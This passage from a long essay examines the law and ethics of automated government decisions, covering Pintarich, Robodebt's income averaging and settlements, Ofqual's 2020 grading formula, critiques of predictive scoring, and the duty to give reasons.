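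The tax office later maintained that it had not yet decided about the interest, and it made a decision on the request in May 2016. Pintarich argued that the office no longer had the power to decide, because the letter had settled the matter. The Federal Court of Australia ruled against him by two judges to one in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). As AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains, the majority held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter looked like such an expression, but no officer had gone through the mental process.

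Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to change as agencies automated part or all of their decision-making. The High Court declined to hear a further appeal in October 2018 because it saw insufficient prospects of success, according to The Tax Institute (2018).

The ruling can be read narrowly, because it concerned an officer who sent a misleading letter about a question nobody had considered, not a system that an agency set up to decide cases. A broad reading would have odd results. Australia's main judicial review statute covers "decisions", so an agency could escape review under it by removing all human thought from the process. It could also disown a computer's favourable letters, as the tax office did here, while collecting on the unfavourable ones. *Deliberation and automation*, an article on the case, argues for a flexible, modern interpretation of "decision".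 That seems right, since a person who receives a demand for money needs a remedy whether or not anyone thought about it first.

### Programmers as lawmakers

Software can also cause an unnoticed change in the law that an agency applies. Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described how automation changed officials' work in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002). In a street-level bureaucracy, officials meet applicants and use their judgement in each case. In a screen-level bureaucracy, they work at a computer that guides and checks what they do. In a system-level bureaucracy, software handles ordinary cases from beginning to end, as with student grants and traffic fines in the Netherlands, and the remaining staff mostly build the system or answer questions about it.

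Bovens and Zouridis argue that automation shifts discretion to system designers, lawyers and IT specialists, who must turn statutory language into instructions a computer can follow. Suppose a student grant depends on whether the student lives with a parent. A caseworker can decide how to treat a student who sleeps at home three nights a week when that case comes up, but a programmer has to settle the question in advance for everybody. The programmer's choice affects far more people than any caseworker's, and legislators and courts are less likely to see it.

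The American legal scholar Danielle Citron showed in *Technological Due Process* (2008) how far such choices can depart from the law. Programmers working on Colorado's public benefits system encoded more than 900 incorrect rules between 2004 and 2007. One denied medical care to women with breast or cervical cancer because of income limits that were not in the law. These rules had the same effect on claimants as legislation, though nobody had voted for them.

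American agencies must normally publish a proposed rule and invite comments before adopting it. Citron argues that a rule mistranslated into code is in effect a new rule that has skipped this procedure, and that the hearings available to claimants are designed to correct one decision at a time. Her remedies include opening the source code to inspection, testing systems against cases with known answers, and recording which rules the software applied to each person. She would also keep automation away from decisions that require case-by-case discretion and bar agencies from encoding informal policies that never went through rulemaking.

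Home-care recipients in Arkansas won on a similar ground. The state pays carers to help disabled people who would otherwise need a nursing home. Nurses used to assess each person and decide how many hours of help to allow. In 2016 the Department of Human Services began using an algorithm that sorted people into groups by their answers to an assessment and allotted hours by group. Many people lost hours of care, though their condition had not improved. Several of them, including Bradley Ledgerwood, sued, arguing that the department's public notice of the change was inadequate because it did not explain that an algorithm would replace the nurses' judgement.

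In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the new method, finding that the recipients were likely to win. The trial court struck down the rule the following year. Both rulings rested on procedure, not on how well the algorithm measured people's needs. This limited the victory, because a department that loses over procedure can usually adopt a similar algorithm once it has followed the procedure.

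### The case that existing doctrine is enough

Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argue in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that machine learning fits comfortably within existing American administrative law. Congress may give an agency broad power if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. A learning algorithm needs a mathematically precise goal, so an agency that uses one may have to state its aims more clearly than it otherwise would. American courts also distrust giving public power to private parties, who may use it for their own benefit, but an algorithm has no interests of its own. Coglianese and Lehr compare algorithms to measuring instruments, which officials already rely on without giving up their authority.

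They take a similar view of due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. Under *Mathews v Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh three factors: what the person stands to lose; the risk of error under the existing procedure, along with the likely value of further safeguards; and the burden those safeguards would put on the government. A more accurate algorithm lowers the risk of error, which counts in its favour. All this assumes that officials remain in charge, choosing the goal and checking that the software works.

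This is a good reply to the claim that software can never lawfully take part in an official decision. It is less reassuring about the people around the software, since a vendor has interests even if its algorithm doesn't. A precise goal can also differ from the statute's. An agency might tell a model to predict which claimants an investigator will label fraudulent, when the statute concerns which claimants were actually overpaid. Coglianese and Lehr describe what a careful agency could lawfully do, not what agencies in Colorado and Arkansas did. Ledgerwood still helps their case, because a court needed only an ordinary procedural statute to stop the algorithm.

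### Robodebt's arithmetic

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, tested old legal doctrine on software far simpler than an opaque scoring system. The Department of Human Services wanted to find people who had been overpaid social security. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) describes the method. A computer took a person's employment income from tax records covering up to a year and divided it evenly among the fortnights in that period. It then compared these assumed fortnightly earnings with what the person had reported at the time.

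Since 2010, the law had required income to be tested fortnight by fortnight, so a person who worked irregularly could be entitled to a full benefit in one fortnight and nothing in the next. Averaging is harmless for someone with a steady wage. But if a woman earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, averaging her annual income of $26,000 over 26 fortnights gives $1,000 a fortnight, an amount she did not earn in any of them.

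A simplified example shows how this becomes a debt. The benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. She reports her earnings honestly, so she receives nothing while she is working and $600 while she is not.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights out of work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Earnings after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
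| Benefit correctly paid | $0 | $600 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | $150 | $150 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | $450 |

The apparent debt is 13 × $450, or $5,850, and the true debt is zero. Averaging also implies that she was underpaid while working, but a search for overpayments does not count that. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, written for The Conversation by an expert who prepared a report for the later public inquiry, points out that students were especially exposed to this error because the Australian tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

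A mismatch triggered an automatic letter asking the person to confirm or correct the income figures. To do so, people often had to find payslips or bank statements from years earlier, sometimes for jobs they had left. If the reply was missing or inadequate, the system treated the averaged figures as correct and raised a debt. The department could then deduct the money from later benefits, seize a tax refund or bank balance, or use private debt collectors.

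Robodebt reversed the burden of proof by making former recipients prove they had been entitled to what they received. Under the Social Security Act, a payment becomes a debt "if, and only if" a provision of the Act makes it one, which normally means the person was not entitled to it. Victoria Legal Aid's *Written Submissions of the Applicant* (2019), filed for a woman challenging her debt, argued that the department therefore had to establish the overpayment before demanding the money. The department had legal powers to get the real figures from employers.

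The government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, roughly $4,100 each on average, and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. By the end of May 2017, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, had rejected income averaging in about 29 cases. The government kept using the method and did not appeal to a court, whose ruling could have settled the question for everyone.

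### Amato and the first Prygodicz settlement

Victoria Legal Aid's client was Deanna Amato, who had received $2,882.20 in student payments in 2012 while working for a café. Six years later the department claimed that she owed $2,924.28, plus a 10% penalty for not replying to its enquiries. The alleged debt was larger than the total it had paid her because the calculation included a fortnight in which she had received nothing. After she complained, a compliance officer corrected that mistake but left the averaging in place.

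Amato had not replied because eight letters went to an old address. According to Victoria Legal Aid's *‘I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice’* (2019), she was no longer receiving benefits and had no duty to update her address. She first heard of the debt in January 2019, months after the department had taken her entire tax refund of $1,709.87. The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court* reports that, once she sued, the department contacted her former employer and found that it had overpaid her by $1.48.

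The government conceded before the hearing, and in November 2019 the court made orders, agreed by both sides, that the demand, the penalty and the seizure were unlawful. There was "no probative material before the decision-maker" to support the assumption that Amato had earned the same amount every fortnight, and her own reports contradicted it. The conclusion that she owed a debt was "irrational, in the requisite legal sense".

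Because the government conceded, no court had to rule on income averaging after full argument. The class action led by Katherine Prygodicz didn't produce such a ruling either, because the parties settled. The government had already withdrawn the averaged debts and promised to refund what it had collected. In June 2021 Justice Murphy approved a further payment of $112 million and declared that debt decisions based solely on averaged tax data were "not validly made". He called the scheme a massive failure of public administration.

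Compensation was harder to win than a declaration. If a debt is invalid, the government must return the money, usually with interest, but an unlawful decision does not in itself entitle anyone to damages for distress. Murphy doubted that the government owed the claimants a duty of care in negligence. He also saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and wrote that one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy as the explanation.

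### What officials knew

The government gave more than 958,000 documents to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The inquiry showed that in late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services had warned that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation, for which the department was responsible. In February 2015, ministers were briefed that the plan would need a change in the law. By March, the proposal prepared for Cabinet did not mention averaging, and it stated that no legislation was required and that the way income was assessed would not change.

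The commission found that Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to ask why the legal advice had apparently reversed. Morrison rejected the findings against him. The commission also concluded that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the beginning of 2017, almost three years before it ended.

These documents reopened the class action and allowed the claimants to allege misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong in which an official acts unlawfully while knowing of, or being recklessly indifferent to, both the unlawfulness and the likely harm. In June 2026 Justice Beach set aside the 2021 settlement orders and approved a new settlement of up to $548.5 million on top of the earlier $112 million. His judgment, the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt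 settlement)* (2026), describes a strong case for misfeasance from 2017 onwards, but because of the settlement the claimants did not have to prove it.

About 125,000 registered claimants will share up to $475 million. Those whose money the government took can choose a fixed $1,750 without proving loss. Others can get $1,000 if they show the debt harmed them, and anyone eligible can seek a larger sum through individual assessment, including up to $50,000 for psychiatric illness. Close relatives of people whose deaths a Robodebt helped to cause can claim if they became mentally ill as a result. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported in September 2026 that the government planned to exempt the money from tax and benefit income tests. It gave the end of the year as the expected payment date, but the court estimated February 2027 for fixed payments and July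 2028 for the rest.

SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. The two settlements and the $1.763 billion in withdrawn debts add up to roughly that amount, so most of the "cost" appears to be money the government was never owed. The government had expected the wider package of measures to save $1.7 billion.

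Individual officials have faced few formal consequences. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) investigated six people referred by the Royal Commission and found in March 2026 that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. According to the NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, Mark Withnell intentionally misled officials during the preparation of the 2015 Cabinet submission, and in 2017 Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The NACC referred neither for prosecution because there was not enough admissible evidence and their key admissions to the investigation could not be used in a criminal trial.

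The government accepted all 56 of the Royal Commission's recommendations, at least in principle, as the ministers Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek noted in their *Statement on the NACC’s Operation Myrtleford report*. It has since implemented those on preparing budget proposals and dealing with the Ombudsman, which make it harder for officials to hide a legal problem. The commission also wanted the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, and the Attorney-General's Department began consulting on one in late 2024. In *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (March 2026), the independent MP Kate Chaney was still calling for stronger regulation.

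### A readable formula without a legal basis

The department that ran Robodebt had no legal power to raise debts on averaged income. The clause allowing computers to make social security decisions did not give it that power, and the debts would still have been unlawful if a compliance officer had done the calculation by hand. Publishing the formula would not have made them lawful either. The formula was a simple division that anyone could understand, which helped people see what was wrong. A learned model with the same error might have lasted longer.

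The department's own lawyers had pointed out that Parliament could supply the missing legal basis by changing the income test. The woman in the example might then have lawfully been thousands of dollars worse off. But ministers would have had to propose in public that someone who earned nothing in a fortnight be treated as having earned $1,000, and defend this to people who could vote against it. Leaving averaging out of the Cabinet proposal avoided that argument.

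The Australian cases leave open the harder question of whether a pattern found in other people's cases can prove that a particular claimant owes money. Averaged income was no evidence of what Amato had earned in a particular fortnight, so the department had nothing to set against her own reports. An agency whose score was right about 95 of every 100 claimants it flagged would have some basis for disputing a claimant's reports, and a court would then have to decide whether that was enough to prove the debt.

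## Judging a person by statistics about others

Philosophers of law have long puzzled over whether statistics about other people can prove something about one person. In a well-known example from L. Jonathan Cohen's *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), 1,000 people attend a rodeo, but only 499 of them have paid. There are no tickets, and nobody saw who came through the gate and who climbed the fence. Civil courts ask only whether a claim is more likely than not, and the chance that any given spectator climbed the fence is 50.1%. By that standard, the organisers could sue all 1,000 people and win every case, including those against the 499 who paid.

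Most people think the organisers should lose. A natural explanation is that we owe it to people to judge them on their own conduct or merit, and the organisers have no evidence about anyone's conduct. Scoring systems seem to violate this principle because a score depends on how similar people turned out.

### Everyone generalises

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer attacked the principle in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). In one of his examples, reported by the Harvard Gazette (2003), statistics show that pit bulls and certain other breeds are more likely to attack, so lawmakers may reasonably single those breeds out. Such a law is unfair to the owners of the many pit bulls that never bite anyone, but Schauer thinks this unfairness alone does not make it wrong.

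Schauer also denies that judging case by case avoids the problem. In a review of the book, David Runciman summarised his point: people who claim to judge each case on its merits simply bring their own generalisations to it. A caseworker who believes a claimant because she answers without hesitating is relying on a generalisation about how honest people talk. Even a payslip is convincing only because payslips are usually right. *Generalizing Disability*, another review of the book, describes Schauer as holding that classification is inevitable and can be desirable.

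Schauer accepts a generalisation only if it has a sound statistical basis, which the Dutch fraud scorecard never had. But his reply shows that individual judgement also relies on statistics, and any defence of the principle has to begin by accepting this.

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, in *We Are All Different* (2011), proposed that treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information one can reasonably get, including statistics. By this test, Robodebt failed because the department could have obtained people's real earnings. Benjamin Eidelson, in *Treating People as Individuals* (2013), gave special weight to information about a person's own choices. A borrower's neighbourhood and her repayment record might predict default equally well, but only the record shows what she herself has done.

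David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher suggested another test in a 2012 article on statistical evidence. Good evidence against someone is evidence we would probably not have if the accusation were false. The organisers' figures would look almost exactly the same if a particular spectator had paid, whereas a claimant's payslip would have been different if she had earned less. The test still holds against Schauer's reply, because evidence can depend on facts about the particular person and still rest on generalisations. England's exam grades in 2020 did badly on this test.

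### How Ofqual calculated the grades

Students in England usually take A-level exams at 18, and universities offer them places on condition that they get particular grades. Grades run from A* down to E, with U for a fail. In March 2020 the government cancelled the exams because of the pandemic. It told Ofqual, the exam regulator, that grades should follow a similar pattern to earlier years.

For each subject, schools had to submit the grade they judged each student would most likely have achieved and a ranking of the student against classmates. They were not allowed to tell students their grades or rankings. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), its technical report, explains why it did not simply award the teachers' grades. In earlier research, about half of teachers' predictions were correct, a third were too high and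 a sixth were too low. Teachers were better at ranking students. In 2020 their grades would have raised the share of A*s from 7.7% to 13.9%, and almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had generally predicted how students would do on a good day. Some schools were more generous than others, so students at cautious schools would have lost out.

That was a genuine problem of fairness. Ofqual's solution was to keep the rankings and, for larger classes, ignore the teachers' grades. A formula predicted what share of each class would reach a given grade or better:

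predicted share = *C* + *r*(*q* − *p*)

Here *C* is the share of the school's students who reached that grade in the subject in recent years. The model adjusted this figure using students' results in GCSEs, the exams taken at 16. The term *q* is the share of this year's class that would reach the grade if the class did as well as students nationally with similar GCSE results, and *p* is the same prediction for the school's earlier classes. The difference *q* − *p* shows whether this year's class is stronger than earlier ones. The last term, *r*, is the fraction of students whose GCSE records Ofqual could match, using the lower of the figures for this year and earlier years. The adjustment is smaller when this fraction is lower.

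Suppose 20% of a school's past students got an A or better, *q* is 25%, *p* is 22% and *r* is 0.8. The predicted share is 20% + 0.8 × (25% − 22%), or 22.4%. In a class of 25 that is 5.6 students, so the top six in the teacher's ranking get at least an A. A final step moved some borderline students up or down to bring national results in each subject close to a national prediction.

A student's own work affected her grade only through her rank. Her GCSE results counted towards the prediction for the class, but they did not decide which student got which grade.

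### An able student at a weak school

Imagine an exceptional student at a school where nobody has got an A* in her subject for years. *C* is zero, so an A* can come only from *q* − *p*. Suppose every record is matched and the rest of the class resembles earlier ones. In Ofqual's published example figures, a student in the top tenth for GCSE results has a 36% chance of an A*, so she adds at most 0.36 of an A* to the class's predicted total, however large the class. Under Ofqual's rounding rule, the top-ranked student got the grade only if that total was at least 0.5. Even if her teacher ranks her first and predicts an A*, she therefore gets an A at best, unless the final national step moves the boundary.

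The formula could also require someone to fail. In Ofqual's worked example, the formula predicted that 96.9% of a class of 35 would get at least an E. The student ranked last therefore received a U, whatever grade the teacher had submitted, largely because some students at the school had failed in earlier years.

Neither result was a malfunction, and neither depended on secrecy. Ofqual published an outline of the model in advance. It held back the precise details until results day because, according to its *Letter to heads of centre* (2020), some schools might otherwise have worked out their results early. After that, anyone could read the formula, and the exceptional student could learn from it why she had missed the A* and that no essay of hers would have helped.

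Ofqual defended the model as accurate. When it tested the method on 2019 results, leaving out schools with fewer than ten entries in a subject, the predictions were within one grade for more than 90% of students in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. Ofqual compared this with the ordinary inconsistency between exam markers. But the test assumed that the schools' rankings were correct, and one grade can decide whether a student gets a university place. The formula's errors also fall predictably on students who are much stronger than their school's past results would suggest, while marking errors can affect anyone.

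### Small classes

A formula based on past grade shares makes little sense for a class of four, so Ofqual relied on teachers' grades for small classes. It measured size by the harmonic mean of that year's entries and the total for the earlier years, an average that stays close to the smaller number. Ofqual used only the teachers' grades when the result was 5 or less, only the formula when it was above 15, and a blend of the two in between. A school with 8 students that year and 24 in the earlier years had a harmonic mean of 12, which gave the teachers' grades a weight of 30%.

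Ofqual expected this to favour students in small classes, because teachers' grades tended to be generous. It reasonably decided not to lower everyone else's grades to compensate. The share of grades at A or above rose by 16.5 percentage points in music, where classes are often tiny, and by 0.8 points in maths. The share rose by 4.7 points in private schools and by 0.3 points in sixth-form and further education colleges.

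Ofqual observed that changes in results always vary by type of school, and it found no evidence that the grading process had introduced bias against any social group. That may well be true of the averages, but it does not explain why a teacher's opinion of a student's work counted for less in a class of 30 than it would have in a class of four.

### Lowered grades and the withdrawal

Students received their A-level results on 13 August. About 39% of the grades, or about 280,000, were lower than the teacher's grade, and 2% were higher. Most of the reductions were by a single grade, but about 25,000 were by two or more. The national share of grades at A or above rose from 25.2% to 27.6%, but this did not help students who had just lost a university place.

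Students could not appeal against their teacher's grade or ranking. The school had to bring any appeal, and the original grounds were mainly administrative, such as the use of wrong data. Shortly before results day, Ofqual also allowed appeals from schools whose past results were a poor guide to that year's students. In doing so, it admitted that the formula could go wrong in such cases, but students still needed their school to appeal for them.

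After several days of protest, Ofqual and the government withdrew the calculated grades on 17 August. The *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records that students got the teacher's grade or the calculated grade, whichever was higher. This helped exceptional students, but it also brought back the unfairness the model was meant to remove, because students whose teachers had predicted cautiously were now at a disadvantage.

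### The case against predictive optimization

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) argues that machine-learned scores have serious flaws of their own, even though a score that uses hundreds of facts about each person might be expected to treat people more individually than Ofqual's crude model did. The paper defines predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual, and then using the prediction to make a decision about them. A college does this if it admits the applicants who a model predicts will get the best first-year marks, but not if it applies a fixed minimum test score or trains a model to imitate its admissions officers. Ofqual's formula falls outside the definition, and fraud models used to find existing overpayments fit it only loosely.

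"Against Predictive Optimization" examines algorithms that make decisions about people by predicting their futures. A search of 387 articles, reports and web pages found 47 possible examples, and the paper studies eight consequential ones. It identifies seven shortcomings and argues that technical changes cannot easily fix them.

A good prediction does not necessarily lead to a good decision. A college might correctly predict that a student will drop out, but extra tutoring will not help if she is leaving to move to another city. The decision can also change the outcome, as when a judge sets high bail for a high-risk defendant and makes reoffending more likely.

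Developers often cannot measure what they want to predict, so they predict something else. COMPAS, the American risk score, predicts arrests because nobody has a record of all crimes, and police are more likely to arrest some offenders than others. ImpactPro, which selects patients for extra care, uses the cost of their treatment as a measure of their medical needs. Wang and colleagues point out that this underestimates the needs of people who have trouble getting treatment.

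A model may also be used on people unlike those in its training data. The Public Safety Assessment, another American pre-trial score, was based on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data, so a threshold that seems sensible in theory leads courts to detain too many people.

Unequal treatment of groups can be mathematically unavoidable. In the earlier example of 100,000 claimants, of whom 2% were overpaid, the agency's first system wrongly flagged 4.1% of the people who were paid correctly. Suppose that in a second group of 100,000, 4% are overpaid, and the system again finds half of them and 20% of its flags are again correct. It flags 10,000 people, 8,000 of them wrongly, which is 8.3% of those paid correctly. A correctly paid person in the second group is about twice as likely to be investigated,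 even though flags are equally likely to be correct in both groups. The agency can equalise the false positive rates only if the groups differ in the share of overpayments found or the share of flags that are correct.

People also adapt to being scored. The COMPAS questionnaire includes a question about whether defendants agree that a hungry person has a right to steal, and they can easily guess which answer is better for them. Wang and colleagues add that a proper system for contesting decisions would use up much of the money that automation saves.

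### How predictable are people's lives?

The remaining shortcoming is that social outcomes are hard to predict by any method. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), by Matthew Salganik and colleagues, describes the best-known test, a competition among 160 teams. The teams received thousands of facts about each of several thousand American families, collected from a child's birth to age nine. They tried to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's school marks and whether the family had been evicted. The best models explained about a fifth of the variation in school marks and material hardship, and only about 5% in the other outcomes. They did little better than a simple formula with four variables.

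Wang and colleagues cite a study by Dressel and Farid in which people with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS did. A formula with two inputs was also nearly as accurate as COMPAS, which could use 137.

Larger datasets and newer methods have improved some predictions. In 2023, Germans Savcisens and colleagues reported that a model trained on government records of the Danish population's life histories predicted early deaths better than existing methods. But ranking a population by risk is different from knowing what will happen to one person, and death may be easier to predict than eviction. Models also cannot use events that nobody recorded or that have not yet happened. For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families from the American study and concluded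 that we should expect many life outcomes to remain unpredictable even with complex algorithms and large datasets.

### Presumed illegitimate

Without relying on a particular theory of legitimacy, Wang and colleagues argue that predictive systems must at least deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency their developers promised, because those promises are why the public has accepted them. Since the same flaws recur in all eight cases, they hold that we should presume any such system illegitimate until its developer shows otherwise. The abstract of the published version, *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), gives a milder form of the thesis, that predictive optimization fails "on its own terms".

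The evidence is concrete for most of the flaws in COMPAS, but partial or circumstantial for all seven in Velogica, a life-insurance score. The presumption is also a generalisation, since it judges a new system by the record of similar ones. Schauer would have little reason to object to that, and the developer, unlike the student at the weak school, gets a chance to show that its system is different. Placing the burden of proof on the developer also seems right because the developer has the data.

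A more serious objection is that people may make worse decisions than the scoring systems. Someone who spends months in jail because a judge guessed wrong has not benefited from being judged individually. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), William Grove and colleagues compared expert judgement with statistical formulas across 136 studies. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and the experts were clearly better in only a small minority of studies. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that using an algorithm for bail decisions in New York City could cut missed court dates by about a quarter while jailing the same number of people, or jail about 40% fewer people with no more missed dates. These estimates came from a simulation, and judges who received the scores might not have followed them.

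Most of the seven shortcomings also apply to judges. A judge deciding on bail also makes a prediction, and gets little feedback on whether past ones were right. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is noisy, costly and biased, and that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would do other serious harm. These points defeat the case for banning all predictive scores, but they don't justify a score whose developer has never compared it with the decisions it would replace.

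As alternatives to both scores and officials' hunches, Wang and colleagues favour simple categories, like the age bands used to allocate scarce Covid-19 vaccines, and lotteries among everyone who meets a minimum standard. They imagine a state that replaces its minimum driving age with a model predicting each teenager's risk of an accident. Accidents fall at first, but families cannot plan, and a rejected teenager cannot find out what counted against her. Few people would want this system, although an age limit is a far cruder generalisation and is unfair to every careful fifteen-year-old. This suggests that people who object to scores may care less about being judged individually than about having a rule they can see and plan around. A minimum driving age is such a rule, and teenagers know the date on which they will meet it.

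### One model, many decisions

Another advantage of human judgement is its inconsistency. Creel and Hellman (2021), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, observe that one automated system can replace thousands of human deciders who each have their own criteria, some good, some bad and some arbitrary. They argue that a single arbitrary decision need not wrong the person it misclassifies. An employer who rejects a good applicant for a silly reason has made a mistake, but the applicant can apply elsewhere. The moral problem arises when the same model, or different models built on the same data, shut the applicant out of a range of opportunities.

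Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject a fifth of the good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same good applicant is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same model, with the same error rate, the chance is one in five. The total number of mistakes is the same in both cases, so a test of the model's accuracy would not reveal the difference.

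Real employers share prejudices, so their decisions are not independent, and in some times and places nearly all of them have turned away the same people. A shared model might even be an improvement if it replaced a common prejudice with a smaller, arbitrary error. Creel and Hellman suggest adding some randomness to the decisions, so that the same person does not lose every time. Employers could also use different models, but this helps only if the models make different mistakes, and models trained on the same data may well make the same ones.

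## The duty to give reasons

Employers seldom have to tell applicants why they were rejected, though someone turned down by every employer would want to know, if only to judge whether to apply again. American lenders must state their main reasons for refusing credit, and many countries require public authorities to give reasons for decisions that go against someone. The duty to give reasons is older than scoring systems, and judges now have to decide whether an agency can fulfil it by citing a score that neither the official nor the person affected can check.

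### What reasons are for

The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw showed in *Reasoned Administration* (2007) that American and European courts value reasons mostly for what people can do with them. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a case about ending welfare payments, the US Supreme Court required officials to base their decision only on the legal rules and the evidence at the hearing. Officials show that they have done this by stating their reasons. In 1987, the European Court of Justice gave another justification for requiring reasons, in the case of a Belgian football trainer whose diploma France would not recognise. He needed to know why France had refused so that he could sensibly decide whether to go to court.

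Judges also need reasons, preferably ones the official recorded when making the decision. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the US transport secretary had approved a motorway through a park without recording his reasons. His department later supplied sworn statements explaining the decision. The Supreme Court called them "post hoc" rationalisations and sent the case back for a fuller inquiry.

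Having to give reasons may also improve the decision. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments on this in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that people thought more self-critically if they knew beforehand that they would have to justify themselves to someone whose views they did not know. People who learned this only after making up their minds mostly defended what they had already decided. An official who sees a high score before opening the file may be closer to the second group.

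Mashaw thinks the courts' account omits the most important purpose of giving reasons. If reasons were only a tool for hearings and appeals, a person with no right to either would have no claim to them. He argues that an authority that coerces people without giving reasons treats them as objects to be managed rather than as citizens able to judge what it does, so he regards reasons as a right in themselves. He quotes Justice Thurgood Marshall's remark that "it is not burdensome to give reasons when reasons exist", from his dissent in 1972 when the Supreme Court held that a state university need not explain why it had let a lecturer go.

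Reasons also guide future conduct. Frederick Schauer made this argument in "Giving Reasons" (1995) and returned to it in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009). A reason is nearly always broader than the decision it supports. Someone who carries an umbrella because rain is forecast implies that he will carry one whenever rain is forecast. An agency that refuses a claim because the applicant missed two appointments has told other applicants what to avoid, and it will have to explain itself if it overlooks the next person's missed appointments. Schauer sees this as a drawback as well as a benefit, since whoever gives a reason loses some freedom in cases nobody has yet foreseen. That is partly why the law does not demand reasons from juries, or from trial judges when they rule on most objections.

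A score alone serves these purposes badly. A claimant who learns only that she scored 0.71 has no reasoning to rebut, and a judge has none to review. The score also does little to bind the agency in later cases, because the same facts may produce a different score after the developers retrain the model.

### Explaining a score and justifying a decision

Ofqual's published formula fully explained why the exceptional student at the weak school received an A, but she lacked a justification, an account of why it was acceptable to grade her that way.

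The two are easy to confuse because the same fact can appear in both. Taylor imagines a lender that refuses a mortgage because the applicant has no long-term loan history. The missing history explains the refusal, but the lender might care about it because a loan history suggests that someone handles credit responsibly, or only because it tends to go with being well off. The second reason is harder to defend. To evaluate the decision, the applicant needs to know why her lack of loan history counted against her.

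The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, gives the example of a child protection score that is high because of the parents' postcode or shopping habits. The parents might understand exactly what raised the score and still see no reason why anyone should investigate them. Pamuk lists five things that a government could justify: the individual decision, the decision rule, the choice of what the system should optimise, how well it was trained for that purpose, and its effects on society. Technical explanations mostly concern the first two. Pamuk wants governments to focus on defending the other three, which officials can discuss in ordinary language even if the model is inscrutable.

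Requiring a government to give reasons for a whole system is a sensible way to hold it to account for a model like Rotterdam's, but a woman whose benefit has stopped still cannot learn from those reasons what she is supposed to have done.

### The argument from self-advocacy

The best-developed case for a right to explanation is Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022). It rests on a general account of rights, which Vredenburgh takes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, as limits on what decision-makers may do. The argument runs roughly as follows:

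1. People have a right to a protection if it is necessary to secure a weighty and widespread interest against a standing threat, at a tolerable cost.
2. People have such an interest in informed self-advocacy within institutions that have power over them and that they cannot reasonably avoid.
3. Opaque rules and opaque software threaten this interest.
4. Explanations are necessary to protect it.
5. Decision-makers can provide them at a tolerable cost.
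6. People therefore have a right to explanation against such institutions.

Informed self-advocacy is people's ability to speak up for their interests when an institution makes its rules, plan their lives around those rules, and get mistakes corrected afterwards. Josef K., in Kafka's *The Trial*, can do none of this, because nobody tells him the charge or the procedure. Vredenburgh's right to explanation applies equally to an opaque bureaucracy that uses no computers, like Kafka's court.

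People can sometimes fight a decision with evidence alone that something is wrong, which might cast doubt on the fourth premise. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs in America in 2012 and 2013, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest rating, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. The friend's tip was enough for the Behms, but Vredenburgh points out that most applicants have no lawyer in the family. They would not know what the test was supposed to measure, or that it might measure it badly, unless the employer had to state why it used the test.

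The explanation a person is owed depends on what they need to do. To object to a rule or its application, people need a normative explanation, meaning the rule and the main reasons in its favour. To plan, they need a causal explanation of what generally leads to the outcome the rule rewards, such as the habits that help people repay loans. Vredenburgh does not think either requires a full history of the individual decision. People affected by Robodebt could often show that a debt was wrong once they knew that the department averaged income.

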